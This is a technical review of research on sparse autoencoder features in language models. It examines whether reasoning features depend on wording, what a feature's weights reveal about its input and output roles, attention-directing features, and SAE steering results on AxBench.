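Inserting a few tokens can't test whether a feature responds to a longer pattern, such as a formal style. Ma and colleagues therefore had Google's Gemini 3 Pro examine up to 20 context-dependent features in each setting. For each feature, Gemini proposed a hypothesis about what the feature detects and wrote two sets of texts to test it. One set contained the suspected pattern but no reasoning, and the other paraphrased reasoning that had strongly activated the feature.

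A text without reasoning counts as a false positive if it activates the feature to more than half its maximum on the original reasoning samples. A paraphrase counts as a false negative if the feature's activation stays below 5% of that maximum. Gemini can revise its idea and try again for up to ten rounds and stops early once it has three counterexamples of each kind.

None of the 248 features examined in the main experiments qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. One feature, for instance, fired on reasoning that contained phrases like "To do this, I first need to". It also fired on directions for tourists walking to a temple, and stopped firing when Gemini rewrote an explanation of image captioning without such phrases.

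This is good evidence that the features depend on wording, but the test is very strict. Gemini writes five candidates of each kind per round, so a feature can fail because of three false positives and three false negatives out of as many as 50 attempts at each. Even a feature that usually tracked reasoning might fail. A useful comparison would be how often features with well-established meanings, such as one for a particular country, pass the same test.

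Some of the false positives are also debatable. One begins with the need to wrap plates separately to pack china securely, then lists the steps. Ma and colleagues count this as non-reasoning text, although their definition of reasoning includes deliberative planning.

### Why sparse training might favour words

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect this outcome. In their simplified model, an activation during reasoning is

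h = a·v₁ + b·g

where v₁ is the direction of a recurring cue, such as "wait", and g is everything else about the reasoning, spread evenly over many other directions. The decoder vectors match these directions exactly and are perpendicular to each other. With the sparsity penalty λ‖z‖₁, the best activation for each direction is then its true size minus λ/2, or zero if its size is below λ/2.

Suppose a and b are both 1, the reasoning part covers 100 directions, and λ is 0.6. The cue keeps an activation of 0.7. Each reasoning direction has a typical size of 0.1 and exceeds the cut-off of 0.3 about 0.3% of the time. The SAE therefore keeps most of the cue and discards nearly all of the reasoning part, even though the two parts are about equally large in total.

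The result depends on the assumption that reasoning is spread evenly over many directions. If a model had a single direction for "the last attempt failed", the penalty would preserve that direction as easily as it preserves the cue.

A different kind of SAE appears to recover some of the missing information. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Qwen3.5-9B-Base activations averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens. They illustrate the problem with "The route is blocked; let's return and try another", which describes backtracking without using the word "wait", and "Please wait by the entrance", which uses the word but doesn't describe backtracking.

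Wang and colleagues chose one feature for backtracking in each SAE and tested it on passages from which they had removed the verbal cues. The feature from an SAE trained to reproduce passage averages detected 66% of these passages, compared with under 5% for the features from two token-level SAEs. The model's activations therefore contain information about backtracking that those token-level features miss. The test measured only detection, so it doesn't show that the model uses this information when it reasons.

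### Whether word-driven features can affect reasoning

Token injection tests only what activates a feature. If "wait" activates a feature in an ordinary sentence, the word is enough to activate it, but the feature may still affect reasoning. Later layers might use it as a signal to check the previous step, much as they seem to respond to the "primary" feature in Gemma-2.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a reasoning feature. Ma and colleagues require it to fire on reasoning however it is worded, and not to fire on text that only sounds like reasoning. They accept that a feature for "wait" could make the model write "wait" and then behave more reflectively, but they don't regard this as evidence that the feature represents reasoning. Galichin and colleagues, who first made their case in 2025, before this criticism, rely more on what happens when they amplify a feature.

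Galichin and colleagues also tested whether the words themselves affect performance. When they prevented the DeepSeek model from writing the ten expressions, its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, fell from 53.3% to 20.0%. Banning the same number of random words lowered it only to 48.6%. A feature that only promotes such words could therefore have a considerable effect on reasoning.

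Words that mark deliberation, such as "wait" and "but", are still a poor measure of whether a model is reasoning. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) compares text from before and after a model settles on its answer. In three models, these two words were among the most frequent markers of deliberation both before and after that point. An intervention that makes a model produce more of them therefore doesn't necessarily make it reconsider anything.

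For the steering tests, Galichin and colleagues added each feature at twice its maximum activation. They first tested all 46 features on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Nine improved accuracy by at least half a percentage point, 29 had little or no harmful effect, and eight lowered accuracy by up to four points. They then tested these nine and one feature that shortened the reasoning on three benchmarks.

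Steering any one of six features improved accuracy on all three benchmarks. The largest gain was on AIME, from 53.3% to 66.7%, or four more correct answers out of 30. On GPQA Diamond, which contains difficult science questions, the best features raised accuracy from 50% to 54%. The MATH-500 gains are less convincing because Galichin and colleagues used the same benchmark to choose the features. They also compared the steered model with an unsteered one, rather than with one steered using random features. The feature with the largest AIME gain slightly shortened the model's reasoning on all three benchmarks, so longer reasoning can't explain its effect.

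Ma and colleagues steered three features in layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B at the same relative strength, choosing them by Cohen's d rather than by their effect on accuracy:

| Benchmark | No steering | Feature 1053 | Feature 0 | Feature 578 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 26.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| GPQA | 37.9% | 13.6% | 20.2% | 33.3% |

The paper describes these effects as minimal changes or degradations, but a fall in GPQA accuracy from 37.9% to 13.6% is large. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and the model may often have failed to give a usable answer. The features can clearly affect the output at this strength, but there was no random-feature control, so the drop may have nothing to do with reasoning.

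Another way to choose features is by their effect on the model's output. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) first selects features that raise the logits of keywords for a particular reasoning strategy, which excludes over 99% of features, and then ranks the rest by how well they control the model. Using these features to redirect models from mistaken lines of reasoning raised accuracy by seven percentage points. Such a feature might fail every test for a genuine reasoning feature, as Ma and colleagues define it, and still be useful for changing how a model reasons.

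Neither token injection nor steering shows whether a model relies on these features when it reasons normally. A more direct test would be to ablate a feature while the model solves problems and count how often the model abandons a wrong approach, whether or not it writes "wait". Ablating random features would serve as a control.

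## Reading a feature's role from its weights

The tests so far all involve running text through a model, so their results depend on the texts a researcher chooses. A feature's encoder and decoder vectors are the same for every text, and multiplying them by the model's matrices gives an estimate of what the feature reads and writes without running the model.

### Prediction and suppression neurons

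An early version of this approach used ordinary MLP neurons. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) applied the logit lens to each neuron's output weights. They described the distribution of the resulting scores over the vocabulary by its kurtosis, which is high when a few scores lie far from the rest, and its skew, which shows on which side those scores lie.

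A prediction neuron raises the logits of a few related tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, and barely affects the others. Its logit effects therefore have high kurtosis and positive skew. A suppression neuron lowers the logits of a related set, such as tokens that contain an opening bracket, so the skew is negative. Gurnee and colleagues also found partition neurons, which divide the vocabulary in two. One raises the logits of tokens that begin with a space and lowers the rest.

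In five GPT-2 medium models trained from different random seeds, prediction neurons became more common from about halfway through the network, but suppression neurons outnumbered them at the very end. GPT-2 uses one matrix for embedding and unembedding, so the researchers repeated the analysis on five Pythia models, which have separate matrices, and found largely the same pattern.

Suppression neurons fire far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. A neuron that suppresses years, for example, tends to fire where a year is likely. A rule based on peak tokens could easily label it "Say (1970)", although it makes "1970" less likely. The weights show whether a neuron makes a token more or less likely, which activations can't show.

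A neuron can have an output role that doesn't show up in its vocabulary scores. One neuron in GPT-2's last layer had large output weights but affected the logits more evenly than any other neuron in the model. GPT-2 rescales the residual stream just before the unembedding, so adding a large vector that favours no token shrinks the differences between all the logits. When Gurnee and colleagues fixed this neuron at higher activations, the model's predicted probabilities became more spread out, but the rank of the correct next token hardly changed.

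### Two projections for each feature

Liu and Deng extended the method to SAE features and applied it to both of a feature's vectors:

r_i = e_i W_Eᵀ

p_i = Norm(d_i) W_U

W_E is the embedding matrix, W_U is the unembedding matrix, and Norm is the model's final normalisation step. The first formula compares the encoder vector with each token's embedding, and the tokens that activate the feature should score highest. The second is the logit lens, and the tokens that the feature promotes should score highest.

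Every feature has a top ten on both lists, even if the tokens have nothing in common. Liu and Deng therefore compared 23 ways of measuring whether a list is coherent and chose three that overlap only moderately:

- Spelling similarity is 1 − (edits / length of the longer token), averaged over all pairs of the top ten tokens. The edits are the single-character changes that turn one token into the other. "Cold" and "coldest" differ by three edits, so their similarity is 1 − 3/7, or 0.57. "Cold" and "ice" have a similarity of 0.
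- Embedding similarity is the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of the top ten tokens. It can recognise that "cold" and "ice" are related.
- Entropy measures how evenly the scores are spread over the top 100 tokens. The scores first go through a softmax, and the entropy is then −Σ p log p. It is 0 if one token takes all the probability and about 4.61 (log 100) if all 100 tokens score the same.

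Feature 0 in layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B promotes words such as "cold", "ice", "frozen", "freezer" and "refrigeration". Its spelling similarity is 0.32, its embedding similarity is 0.42 and its entropy is 0.08. It counts as semantic under Liu and Deng's definition because it passes their cut-offs on all three metrics.

The feature strongly promotes all ten of its highest-scoring tokens, with scores from 75.6 down to 65.0. The entropy is still very low because softmax turns that difference of 10.6 into a probability ratio of about 39,000 to 1. The scores are so large because the formula normalises the decoder vector by itself, as if the residual stream contained nothing else.

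### Cut-offs set at a median

None of the three metrics has a natural dividing line between coherent and incoherent lists. For each model and each projection, Liu and Deng picked one layer, took the median of each metric there, and used those medians as cut-offs for every layer.

| Vectors compared | Model | Layer used | Spelling similarity, at least | Embedding similarity, at least | Entropy, at most |
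|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder and unembedding | Gemma-2-2B | 16 | 0.157 | 0.292 | 0.612 |
| Decoder and unembedding | Gemma-2-9B | 27 | 0.195 | 0.332 | 0.550 |
| Decoder and unembedding | Llama-3.1-8B | 20 | 0.154 | 0.092 | 2.911 |
| Encoder and embedding | Gemma-2-2B | 3 | 0.149 | 0.282 | 4.6048 |
| Encoder and embedding | Gemma-2-9B | 6 | 0.153 | 0.348 | 4.6050 |
| Encoder and embedding | Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 0.144 | 0.028 | 4.5976 |

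The cut-offs are set so that half the features in one layer pass each test. At most 50% of that layer's features can therefore pass all three, and 12.5% would pass if the metrics were independent. Because the pass rate depends on the cut-offs, a rate of 25% doesn't mean that a quarter of the features have a clear meaning. When Liu and Deng moved the cut-offs from the 25th to the 75th percentile, the average pass rate for the decoder side of Gemma-2-9B fell from 50.5% to 10.0%.

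The cut-offs also differ between models. A Llama feature can pass with an embedding similarity of 0.10 and an entropy of 2.5, values that would fail in either Gemma model. The pass rates are more useful for comparing layers within a model than for comparing models, because the pattern across layers changed little under different cut-offs, especially on the decoder side.

The entropy test means very little on the encoder side. The cut-offs are almost at the maximum of 4.6052, so a feature can pass with a nearly flat distribution. For Gemma-2-9B, the cut-off corresponds to top-100 scores with a standard deviation of about 0.02. The encoder formula has no normalisation step, so the scores are small and softmax turns them into nearly equal probabilities. Doubling the length of an encoder vector would lower its entropy without changing the order of the tokens, so the test partly measures vector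 length.

Liu and Deng had Llama-3-70B-Instruct judge whether lists of five top tokens had one coherent meaning. Its answers matched their classification well, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) of about 0.8 to 0.87. But the comparison included only features that passed all three tests or failed all three, which leaves out the difficult cases in between. The model was also given only the token lists, so its answers don't show whether those tokens activate the feature.

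### Early recognition and late prediction

In both Gemma-2 models, the share of features with a coherent decoder list is high in the first layers, falls in the middle and rises again towards the end. The share with a coherent encoder list follows a similar U-shape. Both shares average about 25%.

In Llama-3.1-8B, almost no early features have coherent decoder lists, but the share rises steadily to more than 50% in the last layer. Coherent encoder lists are very common in the first layers and almost disappear after the first third of the model. Liu and Deng conclude that early features recognise input tokens and late features predict output tokens.

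The difference probably arises because Gemma-2 uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, while Llama uses two. At the start of any model, the residual stream is the embedding of the current token. By the end, it has to point towards the unembedding of the next token. An SAE reconstructs the stream at its own layer, so early features tend to lie along embeddings and late features along unembeddings.

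*Representational Capacity* (2026) compared each token's embedding and unembedding vectors in several models that use separate matrices for the two, and found them largely orthogonal. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* reports an average cosine similarity of 0.012 between them in a version of the open model OLMo-1B. Each projection in Llama therefore reflects only the input side or only the output side of the model. When a model uses a single matrix, both projections reflect both sides, and Gemma's U-shape may be Llama's two curves added together.

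### Why shared embeddings blur the two roles

Gemma's "hair" feature promotes "hair" but rarely fires on it. Its decoder vector correctly points along the unembedding of "hair". But an SAE feature reads from and writes to the same place in the residual stream, and in Gemma its encoder and decoder vectors are usually similar. The encoder vector therefore probably points in much the same direction, which is also the direction of the embedding of "hair". The encoder projection would then wrongly list "hair" as a word that activates the feature.

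The "primary" feature has the opposite problem, since the logit lens lists "primary" as a word it promotes. Therefore, in a model like Gemma, neither projection can distinguish detecting content from driving output. A feature's layer is a hint to its role, since detectors are probably more common in early layers, but assigning roles by layer assumes the pattern that the projections were supposed to reveal.

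The shared matrix also resembles an output matrix more than an input matrix. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* compares two versions of OLMo-1B, one with a shared matrix and one with separate input and output matrices. After the best linear alignment, the shared matrix has an average cosine similarity of 0.72 with the separate output matrix and 0.53 with the input matrix. The paper attributes this to early training, when the output layer sends much stronger learning signals. Token lists from a shared matrix may therefore reflect outputs more than inputs, whichever vector a researcher projects.

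The encoder vector is also harder to interpret because its direction partly reflects the text on which the feature should stay inactive. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the vector as a gate that has to keep the feature inactive on most text, which pushes it away from the directions of typical activations.

We can also compare a unit's reading and writing weights with each other, without using the vocabulary. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) sorts MLP neurons by whether they strengthen the direction they read by writing roughly the same direction, weaken it, or write in an unrelated direction. The comparison is less informative for SAE features, because training an SAE to reconstruct its input encourages each feature to write something close to what it reads.

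### Checking what a feature writes

To test the decoder lists, Liu and Deng deleted about 100 semantic features in each of 16 layers, eight in Gemma-2-9B and eight in the second half of Llama-3.1-8B. For each feature, they cut off the text that activates it most strongly at the peak token, then measured how much deleting the feature changed the next-token logit of its top promoted token. For comparison, they deleted another feature in the same layer that fires at the same position, has a decoder vector of similar length, and fails all three coherence tests.

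The semantic feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. The median change in the logit ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 for semantic features and from 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison features. In Gemma, the median change for semantic features was 1.4 at layer 5, 0.8 at layer 20 and 7.1 at layer 40.

This is good evidence that the direct effect predicted by the decoder usually persists through the later layers. The comparison with other features favors the semantic feature, because both deletions are scored on that feature's top token, which there is no particular reason to expect the comparison feature to affect. The semantic feature is also at its peak activation, while the comparison feature only has to be active. Liu and Deng matched the lengths of the decoder vectors, but this does little to correct the imbalance, because both SAE families already set those lengths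 to 1. The size of a deletion depends mainly on the activation, which they did not match.

They also measured how much each deletion changed the probabilities of all tokens. This measure doesn't favour the semantic feature's own word. The semantic features still had much larger effects, but the difference in activation could explain part of that.

The choice of text may also help explain why these effects are much larger than those Cho and colleagues found in Gemma when they averaged over both weak and strong activations.

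In Gemma, a large change in a word's logit after deleting a feature doesn't show that the feature normally helps the model choose that word, because deleting a detector such as the "primary" feature can also lower the logit of the word it detects.

### Checking what a feature reads

Deletion can't test the encoder lists, so Llama's early recognition features, which are half of the contrast between the two models, have not been tested causally. The obvious check is to give the model the listed words and see whether the feature fires. In a related test, Lee and colleagues compared the plain encoder projection with the tokens that activate features in ordinary text and found a poor match.

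Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, built this check into a method called WeightLens, which they use on transcoder features. It keeps only tokens whose scores are at least four standard deviations from the mean. It then adds candidate tokens from earlier features whose decoder vectors align with this feature's encoder vector. Finally, it runs the model on each candidate and discards those that don't activate the feature.

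After this check, 58.8% of the features in GPT-2 small had at least one confirmed token, compared with 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. These figures are easier to interpret than a pass rate based on a median, because each confirmed token activates the feature. The share fell in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama. At layer 12 of Gemma, most features depended on very specific contexts that no list of single words could describe.

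Some features in later layers connect an input word to its usual continuation, as in "apologize for". One feature in layer 21 has both roles, but with different words. It fires on words such as "on" and helps produce phrases such as "the basis of". The description of its output role came from running the model and tracing the feature's contribution to the generated text. WeightLens doesn't validate output tokens, and Golimblevskaia and colleagues treat them as optional because they can be noisy.

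### Features that direct attention

A feature can affect the computation without detecting or promoting a recognisable word. For example, a hypothetical feature that fires on a closing bracket might make the model attend to the matching opening bracket. This would change what information reaches the current position without directly favouring any next token.

An attention head sets how much attention each position receives by computing two vectors at every position, a query and a key. The query encodes what information is relevant to its position, and the key encodes what queries can match there. The dot product of a query and a key gives a score, and softmax turns the scores into shares of attention that add up to 1.

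Gurnee and colleagues had already found neurons that work this way. An attention head that puts all its attention on the beginning-of-text marker usually adds very little to the residual stream, so it is effectively switched off. One neuron in layer 4 of GPT-2 medium increases a layer-5 head's attention to this marker. When the researchers removed the neuron's contribution, the head attended less to the marker and its output grew.

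Liu and Deng looked for such effects in every SAE feature by passing decoder vectors through the next layer's query and key matrices:

s_ij = (Norm(d_i) W_Q) · (Norm(d_j) W_K) / √d_head

Here d_head is the length of the head's query and key vectors. The score s_ij estimates how strongly a position where feature *i* is active would attend to one where feature *j* is active. Liu and Deng then applied softmax across all possible *j*, as if every feature in the SAE were competing for the attention of feature *i*. They defined two attention roles:

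- A query specialist gives more than 95% of its attention to just ten other features, in at least one head.
- A key hub receives an average of more than 25% from the ten features that attend to it most, again in at least one head. Ten features that each give it 30% would be enough. One that gives it 95% and nine that give it nothing would average 9.5%, which is too little.

| Model | Query specialists | Key hubs |
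|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 39.5% | 2.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 53.8% | 6.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.8% | 0.9% |

These shares also depend on arbitrary cut-offs. If the definition of a query specialist required only half of a feature's attention to go to ten features, the share in Llama would double to about 21%. Llama's SAEs have twice as many features as those for Gemma-2-9B, so each feature is compared against more others. In a real forward pass, only a few hundred features might be active at once.

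The formula also omits the rotation that both model families apply to queries and keys to encode the distance between tokens. Without this rotation, the score measures how a position attends to itself. A feature that makes the model attend five tokens back could therefore get a misleading score.

Liu and Deng also say that features participate in attention most in the middle layers. They base this on each feature's average score across all possible keys, summed over the heads, which peaks in those layers. But adding the same amount to all of a query's scores leaves the softmax unchanged, so this average has no effect on the simulated attention. They use the same property to explain why Llama's averages are almost all negative, but it also undermines the peak as evidence of participation in attention.

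In both Gemma models, the number of specialists rises and falls every two layers, which is a better sign that the method picks up something real. The pattern matches Gemma-2's architecture, which alternates between layers that attend only to nearby tokens and layers that attend to the whole text. Llama's layers don't alternate this way, and its counts don't oscillate.

### Deleting attention features

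Liu and Deng tested both attention roles by deleting features. For query specialists, they used KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, to measure how much a deletion changed the head's attention distribution at the position where the feature fired. For key hubs, they measured the change in average attention from later tokens to the position where the feature fired.

| Role | Typical effect relative to a comparison feature | Pairs in which the flagged feature had the larger effect |
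|---|---|---|
| Query specialist | 43 to 2,161 times | 93–100% |
| Key hub | 9 to 37 times | 88–98% |

The ranges cover the medians for different layers of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. The comparison features were again matched on decoder length rather than activation, so the ratios may be inflated. Even so, the features selected by their weights clearly affect the head they are supposed to affect.

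Deleting a key hub typically has a small absolute effect, changing the average attention from later tokens by about 0.1 percentage points. This could still matter if most of the change came from one token. For example, if attention to the hub fell by six percentage points for one of 60 later tokens and didn't change for the others, the average would fall by 0.1 points. If the hub was attracting attention, deleting it should reduce that attention, but Liu and Deng report the size of the change and not how often it was a decrease.

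The experiments also measure effects only up to the attention pattern. They don't test whether the redirected attention changes the next token, so they establish an effect on the model's computation but not an output role.

Looking only at the next layer can be misleading too. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) describes features that, when steered, increased attention to the correct answer in the prompt at an important later layer. Some of them reduced that attention for many heads in the layer immediately after the feature, so a measure based on that layer alone would suggest that they direct attention away from the answer.

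Weights may be most useful for narrowing the search among the many possible pairs of features. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) uses a similar score for attention features in GPT-2 small, where each SAE has 24,576 input features, or about 600 million possible pairs. The weights narrow these to 10,000 candidates for each attention feature. One version of the method then runs the model on text to find the pairs that matter most.

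A scale from detecting content to driving output leaves out features that mainly direct attention. Such a feature would look unimportant for both roles, especially in the middle layers of Gemma, where few features have coherent token lists. Liu and Deng found that features without coherent lists usually had higher attention scores than semantic features in Gemma and in the later layers of Llama, although the two groups overlapped heavily. In Llama's early layers, the features that seem to recognise input words could have the higher scores, so a feature may both detect a word and direct attention based on it.

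## Input scores and output scores

Logit-lens lists alone can't distinguish the "hair" feature, which makes the model write "hair", from the "primary" feature, which doesn't make it write "primary". Arad and colleagues therefore give each feature two scores. They compute the input score by comparing the feature's list with the tokens on which it fires most strongly, and the output score by comparing the list with the tokens that become likely when they amplify the feature.

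### The input score

Both scores use the 20 tokens with the highest logit-lens scores for the feature's decoder vector. Call this list ℓ. For the input score, Arad and colleagues take between 20 and 100 passages from Neuronpedia in which the feature is strongly active and note the peak token in each. If T is the collection of peak tokens, then

S_in = |{t ∈ T : t ∈ ℓ}| / |T|

This score is the share of peak tokens that also appear on the logit-lens list. The "primary" feature scores 0.822, consistent with 37 matches in 45 passages. The "hair" feature scores 0, so it never peaked on any of the 20 tokens it promotes.

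(The formula uses set notation, which would normally count each distinct token once. But the list has only 20 tokens, and no fraction with a numerator of 20 or less rounds to 0.822, so a repeated token must count every time.)

A feature with an input score of 0 can still have an input role, because the score counts a trigger word only if the feature also promotes that word. The "hair" feature must fire on something, perhaps words that often come just before "hair". The layer 22 feature that seems to fire on "et" and promote "al" would probably score close to 0, even though a single word activates it.

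### The output score

For the output score, Arad and colleagues run the model on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and look at its predictions for the next token. They then run it again with the feature amplified by a steering factor of 10. In each run they find the token from ℓ that ranks highest among the model's predictions, and compute

P = (1 − r / |V|) · p

where r is that token's rank, p is its probability and |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, about 256,000 for Gemma-2. The output score is the difference between the two runs:

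S_out = P_amplified − P_original

The "hair" feature scores 0.808. If "hair" is the top prediction after amplification, its rank is 1 and the factor in brackets is 0.999996. The score is then almost equal to the probability of "hair" after amplification, because the model was very unlikely to write "In my experience, hair" without it. The "primary" feature scores 0.000005. Even an amplification of ten times the prompt's highest activation doesn't make any form of "primary" a plausible next word.

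The rank in the formula makes almost no difference. A token with rank r and probability p has r − 1 other tokens at least as likely as itself, and all the probabilities add up to 1, so r times p can't exceed 1. The rank term therefore subtracts at most 1/|V|, or about 0.000004. For any score large enough to matter, S_out is effectively the gain in probability of the highest-ranked token on the list.

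The score counts only one token, so it can underrate a feature that promotes many. If amplification gives ten spellings of a word a probability of 8% each, the model will write one of them 80% of the time, but the score will be only 0.08. The score also uses only one prompt, so it can miss a feature that affects the output only in certain contexts. Goel and colleagues' second "green" feature, which affected the output when the question was about colour codes, might well do nothing after the prompt "In my experience,".

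Arad and colleagues also note that one run is enough if the prompt is neutral, because the original probability is then close to zero. This shortcut is less reliable for a feature whose list contains a word such as "the" or "I", which often follows "In my experience," anyway. Computing one output score takes about six seconds on one A40 graphics processor, so a layer with 16,000 features would take a little over a day. Input scores take almost no time once the activations are available.

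### How the scores change with depth

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features in each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, 6,800 in total. In the first half of both models, input scores tend to be high and output scores near zero. In the last third, input scores fall to near zero and output scores rise. Between these regions, both scores are low, and Arad and colleagues suggest that the features there play intermediate roles.

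A feature can also score low on both because its logit-lens list poorly describes what it does. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, used an automated agent to describe 250 features of Gemma-2-2B, 50 from each of layers 0, 6, 12, 18 and 24. The agent amplified each feature in text that already activated it and recorded which logits changed. One layer-12 feature activates on words about tourism and promotes destinations such as Malibu, Kauai and Puglia. If its logit-lens list contained neither set of words, the feature would score close to zero on both of Arad and colleagues' measures, even though it has a clear trigger and a clear effect.

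For 215 of the 250 features, the agent's descriptions of both the trigger and the effect passed its tests, which rely partly on a language model as judge. In 70.7% of these 215, the trigger and the effect had different meanings. This makes the rarity of high scores on both measures less informative than it looks, because both scores use the same list of 20 tokens. A feature can only score high on both if words from that list match both what activates it and what it makes the model write. Few words directly follow themselves in ordinary text, and a feature that activates on one word and promotes another counts as a pure output feature.

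The input score may also be unreliable in models with separate embedding and unembedding matrices, though this is an inference that Arad and colleagues did not test. The score uses a projection onto the model's outputs to measure what a feature detects. In response to the concern that this projection, the logit lens, fails in early layers, they cite features in layers 0 and 1 with input scores above 0.8, including one that fires on "cleared" and "clearing". But those features come from Gemma-2, which uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. In a model with two separate matrices, such as Llama-3.1-8B, an early feature could fire on "cleared" every time and still have a list of unrelated tokens, giving it an input score near 0. Liu and Deng's finding that almost no early Llama features have coherent decoder lists is consistent with this. The input score might therefore show no detectors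 in the Llama layers where they are most common. Comparing the peak tokens with the encoder projection, or just measuring how often the peak tokens are the same word, would avoid this problem.

### Features that score high on both

A few features do have high scores on both measures. Arad and colleagues give five examples from Gemma-2-2B:

| Layer | Top of the logit-lens list | Word the steered model writes | Input score | Output score |
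|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | have | been | 0.91 | 0.13 |
| 13 | entered | into | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| 17 | long | term | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| 18 | contact | lenses | 0.87 | 0.22 |
| 20 | missions | statement | 0.87 | 0.30 |

In each case, the model outputs a word that often follows the top word on the feature's list. As with the "primary" feature, the later layers seem to respond as if that top word were the most recent word in the input. "Lenses" is 18th on the feature's list, after 17 tokens that are nearly all forms of "contact" in various languages. The output score uses whichever listed token ranks highest after amplification, so the feature can score high because of "lenses".

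The "primary" feature's output score is close to zero, probably because its companion word, "school", isn't among its 20 tokens. The difference between an input feature and one that both detects content and drives output may therefore depend on whether a companion word is among those tokens.

To check this explanation, Arad and colleagues measured the pointwise mutual information between the top word on each feature's list and the word the steered model wrote. This is the logarithm of the ratio between how often two words occur together and how often they would if they were unrelated. It is 0 for unrelated words and positive for pairs like "contact lenses". Features with input scores of at least 0.1 had clearly higher values, whatever their output scores. Features with high output scores and low input scores had negative values on average, because the model usually wrote the listed word itself,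 and a word rarely appears twice in a row. The comparison covers only 100 to 200 word pairs per model, but it supports the view that a feature with two high scores is a poor choice for steering, since it produces a word that accompanies the intended word instead of the intended word itself.

### Whether the output score predicts steering

Arad and colleagues first tested the score by steering each feature on 50 neutral openings, such as "She saw a", and generating up to 20 tokens. They measured generation success, the average number of tokens from ℓ per generated text. They tried 12 steering factors from 0.2 to 20 and discarded those with generation success above 3, which they associate with poor coherence. They then chose the remaining factor with the best ratio of generation success to perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns the text a lower probability.

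Without selection, average success was about 0.5 to 0.6. Removing features with output scores below 0.01 discarded about 60% of all features and raised success by around 0.4. With a threshold of 0.9, success reached 1.1 to 1.4. Removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference. Much of this gain comes from favoring late layers, where high output scores are concentrated. Keeping all the features in roughly the last 40% of layers gave a success of about 0.8, and selecting by output score within those layers raised it to 1.1 to 1.4.

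This test is partly circular because the output score is high if amplifying a feature makes a token from ℓ likely, and generation success counts tokens from ℓ. The test still shows that an effect on one token after one prompt carries over to longer texts, other prompts and weaker steering. It doesn't measure whether the model writes about the intended concept or whether the text is good.

### AxBench

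AxBench, a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), compares SAEs with prompting, fine-tuning and several simpler methods on two tasks that correspond closely to the input and output roles. In concept detection, a method has to tell texts that contain a concept from texts that don't. In steering, it has to make the model include the concept in its answers to ordinary instructions.

For steering, a language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it includes the concept, whether it follows the instruction and whether it is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

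score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

If any rating is 0, the score is 0. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives examples from Gemma-2-9B. With an "alcohol" feature amplified, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then added advice to drink responsibly. Ratings of 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency give a score of 1.5. With a "China" feature amplified, the model answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with the sights of Beijing. The concept rating was 2, but the instruction rating was 0, so the score was 0.

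Wu and colleagues found that SAEs were not competitive on either task, and that prompting was the best method for steering. They had chosen SAE features by their existing labels, which describe what activates each feature. They also tried choosing the feature that best detected the concept in labelled examples, but this barely changed the steering score, which went from 0.191 to 0.186 in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and from 0.140 to 0.143 in layer 31.

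### Checking the threefold gain

Arad and colleagues repeated the steering task with the same 1,000 pairs of concepts and features, half from each layer, and kept only features whose output scores reached a threshold. The other methods' scores are those that Wu and colleagues had published:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, published | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
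| SAE, output score at least 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Difference in means steers along the difference between the model's average activations on texts with and without the concept. ReFT-r1 learns a direction from labelled examples, and LoRA fine-tunes the model by training small additional matrices.

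The paper reports a two- to threefold improvement. The best filtered scores are 2.9 times the published SAE scores in layer 20 and 3.4 times in layer 31. But the filter can't be responsible for all of this, because the rerun without a filter also beat the published scores. The best filtered scores are about 1.9 times the rerun's scores in layer 20 and about 1.2 times in layer 31, so most of the improvement in layer 31 was there before any selection.

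Arad and colleagues suggest that their unfiltered scores were higher because they had to sample their own instructions, or because the ratings are unstable. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge, whereas the standard AxBench procedure uses GPT-4o-mini. The order of averaging may also have raised their scores. As Jørgensen and Hansen describe it, AxBench takes the harmonic mean of each answer's three ratings, then averages the results across answers. Arad and colleagues describe averaging each rating over five answers first, then taking the harmonic mean, which never gives a lower score and often gives a higher one. For example, suppose one answer has ratings of 2, 0 and 2 for concept, instruction and fluency, and another has 0, 2 and 2. Under the AxBench method, both answers score 0, so the final score is 0. Under the other method, the average ratings are 1, 1 and 2, and the final score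 is 1.2.

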